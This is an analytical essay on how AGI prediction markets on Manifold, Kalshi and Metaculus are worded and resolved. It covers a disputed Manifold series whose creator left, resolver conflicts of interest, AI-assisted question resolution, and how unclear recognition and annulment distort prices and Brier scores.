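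None of this helped much with "Will we get AGI before...?", a series of 25 markets with deadlines running to the start of 2048. The creator, who used the name RemNi, had not settled on a definition. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi wrote that the plan was to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means, and to write a list of criteria if no suitable one turned up. RemNi never posted the list and had deleted the account by about March 2025, so traders had only a one-paragraph description and could not ask its creator to clarify it.

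A moderator called dreev first suggested that the series should copy Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test, which supplies the countdown clock on the site's AI page. Many traders on the "before 2026" market disliked the idea. Some had bet No because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test as proof. One argued that judges who know the weaknesses of current models will ask so many trick questions that people fail too. Others wanted to keep RemNi's text unchanged. dreev replied that nobody wanted to change it, but that somebody had to define phrases such as "learns quickly".

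The obvious alternative was the drop-in remote worker standard, which dreev had used in their own market, but traders disagreed about whether it was stricter than RemNi's text. dreev then disclosed a conflict of interest. dreev was "betting heavily on NO" across these markets and expected the remote-worker standard to be the harder one to meet, so choosing it would help dreev's bets. dreev joked about preferring the Turing test to avoid any accusation of bias.

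dreev also reported universal agreement that AGI would at least have to pass a long, adversarial Turing test. A trader had already rejected this, on the ground that many humans would fail one.

On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, made dreev's market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, the baseline for the series. If that market resolves No for a given year and every earlier year, the matching market in the series is settled, but after a Yes, according to the notice on Manifold, "we dig into the nitty gritty". The same notice appears on the markets for 2027, 2028 and 2029 (*Will we get AGI before 2029?*). It refers traders to a comment on the "before 2026" market for guidance on what a Yes "might look like", wording that leaves the moderators free to decide otherwise.

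A Yes therefore requires two decisions, while a No requires only one. In a hypothetical example, if the baseline has a 20% chance of a Yes before 2028 and the moderators would confirm three out of four such results, RemNi's market should trade at 15%.

An automatic No is safe only if the baseline is at least as easy to satisfy as RemNi's text. That is probably true of learning, but not of cost. The baseline excludes an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person, and RemNi's text does not. Suppose a company announces in December 2027 an AI that can do any intellectual task, at half a professional's speed and ten times the salary. The question would resolve No even though RemNi's text points to Yes, because the moderators have promised to follow the baseline.

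The "before 2026" market presumably resolved No. Traders gave it a 5% chance in Manifold's copy from April 2025 and 1.1% in early November. Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* (2025) resolved No. In 2026, traders still gave "before 2027" a 3% chance, which would make no sense if moderators had already ruled that AGI existed.

The change of resolver may have affected prices before anyone made a ruling. When a trader asked why the 2027 market had fallen, one reply was that people had noticed RemNi was gone and expected moderators to be "predictably more conservative". If so, part of the fall had nothing to do with AI. Another trader thought enthusiasm about new models had faded.

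### A resolver with a bet

Stralor's decision gave dreev a lot of influence. dreev wrote the baseline market, bets in it, and has large No positions in the series that depends on it. In the discussion below the baseline market, dreev defends creators who trade in their own markets. dreev creates most of their own markets in order to bet in them, and argues that an honest creator with a position may even favour the other side for fear of seeming biased. dreev thinks a creator who explains every decision is much better than one who writes vague rules and doesn't bet.

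One trader sold their shares because any AGI market would involve judgement calls. Another proposed working out the criteria in a temporary market, which dreev could cancel before opening the real one. dreev thought it simpler for people to wait until they were satisfied with the criteria, and suggested that a critic could open a rival market, with a third market on whether the first two would resolve differently.

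dreev has promised to hear objections and hand over the final decision if necessary, but admits that traders must trust dreev to judge when it is necessary. Disclosure lets cautious traders stay away. It does less for those already in RemNi's series, who made their bets before dreev's market had anything to do with them.

### Refunds and partial answers

The traders could have asked Manifold to cancel the whole series, but one of them objected that cancelling a long-running market can take back profits years after people made them. For example, a trader who bought Yes at 5% and sold at 15% in 2025 would lose that gain if moderators cancelled the market in 2028.

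dreev, who strongly opposes cancellations, makes the case in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*. If an event only partly happened, the creator can resolve the market to a probability such as 75%. dreev accepts cancellation for questions that predict nothing, such as whether a politician is good, and for cases in which the rules provide for it.

Suppose a trader pays 15 mana for 100 Yes shares in an AGI market. If the market is cancelled, the trader gets the 15 mana back. If it resolves at 60%, perhaps because the AI does every job but learns nothing from experience, the trader gets 60 mana. This seems fairer than forcing a Yes or a No, but the resolver has to justify 60% rather than 40% or 80%, and the rules give no guidance on that choice. Metaculus has no option to resolve at a percentage, so the same case there would have to end in Yes, No or no outcome.

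### Questions that AI writes and resolves

Professionally written questions have these problems too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues write that questions on Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus "frequently require annulment or face disputes over resolution", and they put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. Bosse and colleagues, who work at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, tested whether AI agents could write and resolve questions more reliably.

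Their system started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 draft questions and added precise resolution criteria. Other agents then rated each question's quality, its clarity and the chance that an AI could resolve it. The system kept only questions with top marks on all three, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. All had deadlines between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

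In January 2026 three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched the outcome of each question. They disagreed on 131, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then decided. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five. An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The system had made four errors in that sample. It had answered two questions wrongly and failed to annul two of the three that the expert would have annulled.

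Bosse and colleagues converted these counts into estimated rates by starting from the assumption that every possible rate was equally likely:

questions needing annulment = (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

wrongly resolved questions = (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

The 3.9% is about half of Metaculus' 8%, but it is based on three cases, and its 95% interval is 1.1% to 8.4%. When other expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions in advance, they rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The comparison also favours the automated system because its questions closed within three months, which leaves less time for an assumption to fail than ten years does.

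The results provide little evidence about AGI questions. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, including court cases, hurricanes and the war in Gaza, but none is about AI. A question about "human-level" AI would probably have failed the check for clarity. The system also had the most trouble confirming that an event had not happened when the press would not have covered it. Resolving a question about whether anyone has secretly built AGI as No is an extreme case of this.

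The choice of model also mattered, since all five annulments came from Claude and the Gemini copies would not have annulled any questions. A resolver that rarely annuls would tend to give a definite answer on AGI even if the evidence did not support one.

Some traders already rely on AI for such rulings. In Manifold's *AI singularity props*, users can ask an AI to clarify the rules or check whether a market should resolve. When a user asked what would count as xAI announcing AGI, the AI specified an official statement by an authorised representative, such as Elon Musk in a blog post or on a verified company account, and left the definition of AGI to xAI. These conditions are more precise than Kalshi's one-sentence rule, but the AI added them after the market had opened, which raises the same fairness problem as a Metaculus administrator clarifying a question late.

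### Scorecards outside the platforms

Analysts also grade predictions that did not start as forecasting questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, one analyst graded eight of its predictions. Three, including growth in AI investment, were on track; one was wrong; two were open; and two were too early to judge.

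The analyst graded the prediction of AGI by 2027 "open". The analyst took the prediction to mean that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and judged that they were strong at coding but had not yet been shown to carry out research from start to finish alone. The scorecard listed 18 months remaining, which put the deadline at the end of 2027. That is a year later than in the Manifold market where "by 2027" meant before 2027 began.

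The analyst stated in advance what evidence would change each grade, so readers can check later whether the analyst kept to that standard. For example, the prediction that open-source AI would fade is marked wrong on the scorecard because the best open models were only about three to six months behind. That grade would return to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

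The grade still depends on what Aschenbrenner meant. The analyst chose the interpretation a careful reader would have had in 2024, not the one easiest to defend in hindsight. The prediction was correct if he meant only that the very best models would remain proprietary. One commenter thought it was a miss, but not a clear one, and the analyst conceded that the margin was not huge.

A scorecard can grade a prediction as "on track" before its deadline and change the grade as evidence comes in. No platform could pay traders on that basis. The analyst also chose, interpreted and graded the predictions, and has an interest in attracting readers to the scorecard's website. Claude helped with much of the research and drafting. The analyst discloses all this and admits that concrete predictions are easier to grade than strategic ones, which may matter more.

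Authors also grade their own predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions partway through the year and finds that one about video games seems to have failed already, after Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. It then gives a 20% chance that an AI will win the card game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. The AI must get about as much practice as the person, and its developers must not have trained it on guides to the game or tuned it to play. These conditions are specific enough that a stranger could almost grade the forecast. By contrast, a market on whether public discussion would turn away from AGI depends on the personal judgement of the columnist who predicted it, as a trader on Manifold explained when someone asked for the criteria.

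### Fixed text, a trusted judge or a panel

| Resolver | Predictability | Fidelity to intent | Exposure to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, applied literally | High in cases the writer foresaw, poor in others | A technicality can defeat it | Low once published, but the writer may have bet |
| One trusted judge | Good if the judge's views are well known | High while the judge is available | High, since nobody else votes |
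| A panel | Poor until the members are known | Good if they agree on the purpose | Lower, unless they share an interest |

Fixed criteria can fail to measure the ability people care about. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky complained that the official challenge required developers to release the AI openly before the contest began, a condition that even a system that solved every problem could fail. The market instead resolves Yes if either of them acknowledges success. This rule is closer to what they disagreed about, but it lets Yudkowsky, who thought success more likely, resolve the market Yes on his own. Requiring Christiano's agreement would have made a Yes more convincing.

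Precise questions also take work to write. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one commenter thought that many people would not bother to ask their questions if every question had to meet Metaculus' standard.

A judge who publishes rules in advance can be nearly as predictable as a text. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz promises to resolve some markets early, even if the outcome is unknown. The conditions include a price above 95% or below 5%, and Mowshowitz's agreement with that price. Under those rules, the "before 2027" market, at 3%, could have ended months before its deadline. Some traders would object, but they would know the rules before they bet.

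A single judge may leave, as RemNi did. People can appoint another afterwards, but by then they know who would gain from each answer. Two people bet in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat by the end of 2021, but they did not define "restaurant" or "regularly sells". According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, they eventually needed an arbiter, who had to make the terms more precise before ruling.

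Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that could be among the top 1% in importance, and can replace a member who is unavailable. A panel on Manifold has less institutional support. One market on whether AI research will become mostly autonomous depends on judges reviewing 20 papers, but Manifold listed only one judge and two vacancies while people were already trading, so they were betting partly on who would fill the vacancies.

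A panel with a short written rule is probably the best choice for a question about AGI before 2028, provided the platform names the members and their substitutes before trading opens and bars them from betting. The members could also publish rulings on a few imaginary cases, such as an AI that does every remote job but never learns, or a president who personally believes AGI has arrived. These rulings would give forecasters precedents, which RemNi's traders never had.

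## How disputed recognition changes the odds and the scores

Published odds of AGI before 2028 vary widely, although the questions have nearly the same headlines. In April and May 2026, Kalshi traders gave about a 41% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2028. Solflare's copy of Kalshi's OpenAI-only market showed 26% in April, and Manifold traders put AGI before 2028 at 15% in May. A little later that year, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for "general" AI.

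| Question | What triggers a Yes | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Four easier tests | About 54% |
| Kalshi, any company | An announcement | About 41% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | An announcement by OpenAI | 26% |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Four harder tests | Below 25% |
| Manifold | A moderators' decision, with a work criterion as baseline | 15% |

By early December the Metaculus estimate for "general" AI had moved seven months earlier, to April 2030. The Kalshi and Manifold prices predate GPT-6 Astra, and it is hard to guess which way the launch would have moved them, because Brockman hinted at AGI without formally announcing it.

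The two Kalshi prices are consistent. An announcement by OpenAI also counts as an announcement by a company, so the 15-point gap is the chance that another company announces AGI before 2028 and OpenAI does not.

### How much thin trading explains

None of these prices is precise. The Manifold market had 271 traders in late October 2025 and 305 in May 2026, and the price was 15% on both dates. Traders have little reason to correct a small error in a market that closes so far in the future. Someone who thought in May that the right price was 10% could buy 100 No shares for 85 mana, with an expected payout of 90 mana, a return of about 6% over 20 months.

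Prices on the same site can also fit together badly. In April 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance of AGI before 2029 at 29%. Together with the 15% for AGI before 2028, this implies about a one-in-six chance that AGI arrives in 2028 if it has not arrived already. The Information had earlier reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI as likely to come before 2036 as after. Going from 29% to 50% between the start of 2029 and the start of 2036 takes only about a 5% chance each year. Traders may have changed their minds between the two dates, but it is hard to see why the yearly chance would fall by more than two-thirds in 2029.

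Errors like these could account for several percentage points of difference between two markets, but probably not for most of the gap between 15% and 41%.

### Why one belief can produce several prices

Let A be the event that AI reaches the human level before the deadline, under whichever definition the forecaster cares about. Let R be the event that something triggers the question's rule in time. Then

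P(Yes) = P(A) × P(R given A) + P(not A) × P(R given not A)

P(R given A) is the chance that the rule detects human-level AI if it exists, and P(R given not A) is the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 50% chance but expects companies and academics to argue about it for years. They think the rule has a 30% chance of triggering in time if A happens and a 5% chance if it does not:

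0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

This forecaster should give 17.5% on the question, although they think human-level AI is as likely as not.

You cannot calculate P(A) from the price alone, because the formula has three unknowns. All three sets of beliefs in the next table give exactly 15%, the Manifold price.

| P(A) | P(R given A) | P(R given not A) | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
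| 15% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| 50% | 28% | 2% | 15% |

Only the forecaster in the middle row can read the price as the chance of human-level AI. In general, recovering that chance requires estimates of the other two quantities:

P(A) = (P(Yes) − P(R given not A)) / (P(R given A) − P(R given not A))

If the chance of detection is between 30% and 90% and the chance of a false alarm is between 2% and 20%, the 26% price for an OpenAI announcement is consistent with a P(A) anywhere from about 9% to 86%.

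The formula also shows that the spread between Kalshi and Manifold need not reflect any disagreement about AI. A single forecaster who gives human-level AI before 2028 a 20% chance could accept all three prices. The detection and false-alarm rates here are invented to fit those prices.

| Market | P(R given A) | P(R given not A) | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | 85% | 30% | 41% |
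| Kalshi, OpenAI | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| Manifold | 55% | 5% | 15% |

A forecaster who gives A only a 5% chance could accept them too, by assuming more false alarms. The forecaster would then have to assume a false-alarm rate of about 38% for the any-company market, which is high but not absurd. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts three times that Huang has declared that AGI is here. In March 2026 Huang defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but the September post did not mention that standard. Under a rule that accepted any chief executive's word about any company's model, a question would have resolved Yes some time ago.

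A steady price is also poor evidence that opinion about AI has stayed the same. With the 30% and 5% in the first example, a forecaster who raised P(A) from 50% to 60% would raise their forecast on the question by only 2.5 points. A price can also jump when nobody has learned anything about AI's abilities. If the forecaster heard that OpenAI was planning to use the term AGI for its next model, whatever the model could do, they might raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 40%, which would double their forecast to 35%.

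### What annulment does to the scores

A forecaster who gives 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the question resolves Yes, 0.49 if it resolves No, and no score if the platform annuls it. Annulments of AGI questions are most likely when an AI has come close to the human level or has arguably reached it, because the questions are easier to resolve when AI falls far short. Annulments can therefore bias the results, whereas random ones would only waste forecasters' effort.

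Suppose a question has a 20% chance of a clear Yes, a 30% chance of annulment and a 50% chance of a clear No. Only the first and last produce a score, so the chance of Yes among scored outcomes is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

An annulled question doesn't count towards the forecaster's score, so their best forecast leaves out the 30% chance of annulment. They see a 20% chance that the platform will declare a Yes, but their best forecast is 29%, which is 20% divided by the remaining 70%.

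The chance of human-level AI could differ from this 29%. It would be 20% if none of the annulled worlds contained human-level AI, 35% if half did, and 50% if all did. It would be 29% only if human-level AI were as common in the annulled worlds as in the scored ones, which is unlikely because questions are annulled mainly when the case is close.

For most questions the distortion is small. At Metaculus' historical annulment rate, which Bosse and colleagues put at about 8%, a 20% chance of a clear Yes would become about 22% once annulled outcomes are excluded. Nobody knows the rate for questions about AGI, since few have reached their deadline.

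The treatment of unclear cases can also decide which forecaster scores better. The next table keeps the same 20%, 30% and 50%. It compares the Brier scores of a forecaster who gave 70% and one who gave 20%, averaged over the outcomes that count.

| What the platform does with the unclear 30% | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Annuls the question | 0.376 | 0.211 |
| Resolves it Yes | 0.290 | 0.340 |
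| Resolves it No | 0.410 | 0.160 |

The cautious forecaster does better than the optimistic one if the platform annuls the question or resolves it No, and worse if it resolves it Yes. A resolver who interprets the criteria generously would therefore reverse their ranking, even with no change in what AI can do.

Scorecards have a similar problem with predictions that are still open, although these will eventually count and annulled questions never will. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 predictions in September, of which one had come true, four had failed and six were open. It leaves open predictions out of its success rate, which was therefore 20%. If the three it marks as on track come true and the other three fail, the rate will rise to 36%. Predictions with early dates are graded first, and they tend to come from the boldest forecasters.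 Three of the four failures were for 2025, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human. The first results therefore probably make forecasters look worse than they will later.

### Whether forecasters answer the headline or the fine print

These calculations assume that forecasters predict whether a question's resolution criteria will be met. Some may go by the headline instead, and people have argued for years about how many do so on the Metaculus questions. One summary presented a Metaculus AGI date as the date when AI would be better than people at all relevant tasks. When a critic asked where the criteria required this, the summary's writer admitted that they didn't, but thought the term AGI implied it. The critic considered the summary misleading, expecting forecasters to give the exact wording quite a lot of weight. In another exchange, one person wondered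 how many forecasters had read the criteria at all, and another replied that most regular users of the site were used to checking how a question's wording differs from its intent.

Market prices offer some evidence that traders read the rules. The OpenAI market is at 26%, while Manifold's market on whether anyone will achieve AGI before 2028 is at 15%. OpenAI achieving AGI by then can't be more likely than someone achieving it, so the higher price makes more sense if traders in the OpenAI market are forecasting an announcement rather than answering the headline. They may also just be more optimistic than Manifold's traders.

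Comparing two markets on the same site removes part of that doubt. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI singularity props* showed a 12% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, while Manifold's market on AGI itself before 2027 has stood at 3%. Traders seem to have thought a premature announcement much more likely than AGI. But only ten people had traded in the first market, and they may not have considered it carefully, since they gave Anthropic an 11% chance of announcing AGI, almost the same as OpenAI, even though Anthropic's chief executive prefers another term.

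A better test would change the rule and keep the headline. Manifold's moderators did this on 2 November 2025, when they tied the "before 2028" market to dreev's remote-worker market. The price was 15% in late October and 14% in early November. This small difference is weak evidence that traders ignored the change, because perhaps hardly anyone had traded in between. The number of traders was 271 both times, and the total amount traded was still about 130,000 mana. Traders may also have already allowed for the change, since the moderators had discussed it in public.

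Other forecasts suggest that people have the headline in mind. Metaculus asks what the world will be like five years after AGI. The median forecasts are that 39.7% of Americans will have jobs, compared with about 60% in recent years, and that the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year. Those would be huge changes to follow from an AI that had passed a Turing test, two written tests and a model-building task. The forecasters were probably imagining an AI that could do most people's work, or they may expect much stronger systems to follow soon after the tests. A separate group gave a median of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Only 28 people answered the question about jobs and 35 the one about growth, compared with about 1,900 for the date of "general" AI, so the answers may not represent the larger group.

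Where people bet money, traders who read the rules can profit from those who don't, which should push prices towards the probability that the question resolves "yes" under those rules. This effect is weaker if the rule is as vague as RemNi's description of AGI, because a trader might reasonably expect the moderators to follow the ordinary meaning of the headline.

### Several questions instead of one

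A platform can separate ability from recognition by asking about each, and about both together. Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance that AI will match professionals on a named set of freelance projects before 2028, a 26% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI by then, and an 18% chance of both. The implied chance of an announcement is 45% if AI passes the freelance test (18/40) and 13% if it does not (8/60). These are the detection and false-alarm rates, which cannot be worked out from a single probability. They apply to passing the freelance test, not to human-level AI itself, but a resolver can check the test result.

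Separate markets for each company leave a wide range for the chance that at least one will announce AGI. *AI singularity props* gave OpenAI 12%, Anthropic 11%, xAI 11% and Google DeepMind 10% for an announcement before 2027. If the four decisions were independent, the chance of at least one announcement would be about 37%. If the companies would all announce together or not at all, it could be as low as 12%. A joint question on whether any of them will announce AGI would show which figure is closer to traders' views, but it would also spread the same few traders over one more market.

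A conditional question can ask how likely people are to recognise human-level AI if it passes a given test. One example is "If AI passes the freelance test before 2028, will most surveyed researchers say by the end of 2029 that human-level AI exists?" The platform annuls the question if AI fails the test, so if AI has a 40% chance of passing, there is a 60% chance that the forecasts go unscored. Annulment does not distort the answer, because the forecast covers only the cases in which AI passes. The condition must also be easy to check. People may never agree on the starting date for a question about the world "five years after AGI".

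### Graded outcomes

Another remedy is to ask for a number instead of a Yes or No. Metaculus asked what the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, would be before 2027, and the median answer from 755 forecasters was 96.5. Nobody had to decide which score counts as human-level, but the question still needs to specify the test setup.

Grades can also be verbal. According to Lee, the *State of AI Report* graded its ten predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 45% if a partial hit counts as half, 20% if it counts as a miss and 70% if it counts as a hit. The middle grade avoids forcing doubtful cases into Yes or No, but when half the predictions fall into it, the overall result depends mostly on how much a partial hit counts. A platform should announce that value before anyone makes a forecast.

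Kalshi used a less satisfactory kind of partial outcome for Cardi B's halftime appearance. Fortune reported that Kalshi paid 26 cents on each Yes, the last price before it paused trading, while Polymarket's contract first resolved Yes and traders disputed the result. A 70% forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.19 against an outcome of 0.26, compared with 0.09 if the outcome were Yes. Settling at the last price makes the traders' opinion the outcome. If traders in an AGI market expected this, they would have a reason to forecast each other's bets, and a large trader could try to move the price just before trading stopped.

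Financial markets produce numbers that no resolver has to interpret. In Roytburg's article, the economist Basil Halperin argues that AGI would show up in real interest rates, the yields on inflation-protected US government bonds. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth by five or ten points, rates would rise far beyond their usual range. Share prices are harder to interpret because they also reflect competition and risk. After Huang's September post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%.

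Real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres. Astra's launch added little to the rise. Roytburg also describes a study in which the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin thinks such a fall would suggest that investors were disappointed.

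A question about the real interest rate at the end of 2027 would be easy to settle, and a chief executive's declaration would affect the rate only if investors believed it. But the question would measure expected growth, not human-level AI. If an AI could do every office job but employers were slow to use it, real rates might hardly move. Government borrowing and central banks' decisions also affect real rates.

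### A question about the resolver

The easiest addition to an existing AGI question is a second question about how the resolver will rule on the first, with Yes, No and annulment as the possible answers. Suppose forecasters give 29% on the main question and 30% for annulment on the second. Multiplying the 29% by the 70% chance that the main question is scored recovers the 20% chance of a clear Yes. Readers can then see how much of the uncertainty is about AI and how much is about the ruling.

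The second question is easy to settle because the platform publishes its decision. It would have helped the traders in RemNi's markets, who had to combine both kinds of uncertainty in one price. But resolvers would see a public forecast of their own decision, and a price of 90% for annulment might make annulment feel like the safe choice. Anyone with influence over the ruling could also profit from it, so the platform would have to bar resolvers from betting on either question.

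Even a perfect forecast of the ruling doesn't show whether human-level AI existed in the annulled cases. To find out, the platform would need to ask a panel to revisit them, perhaps in 2030, when more evidence about the systems of 2027 is available. The panel could find that a system had qualified, but the original forecasts would remain unscored under the rules people had accepted. The platform should therefore keep those forecasts and publish separate scores based on the panel's verdict.
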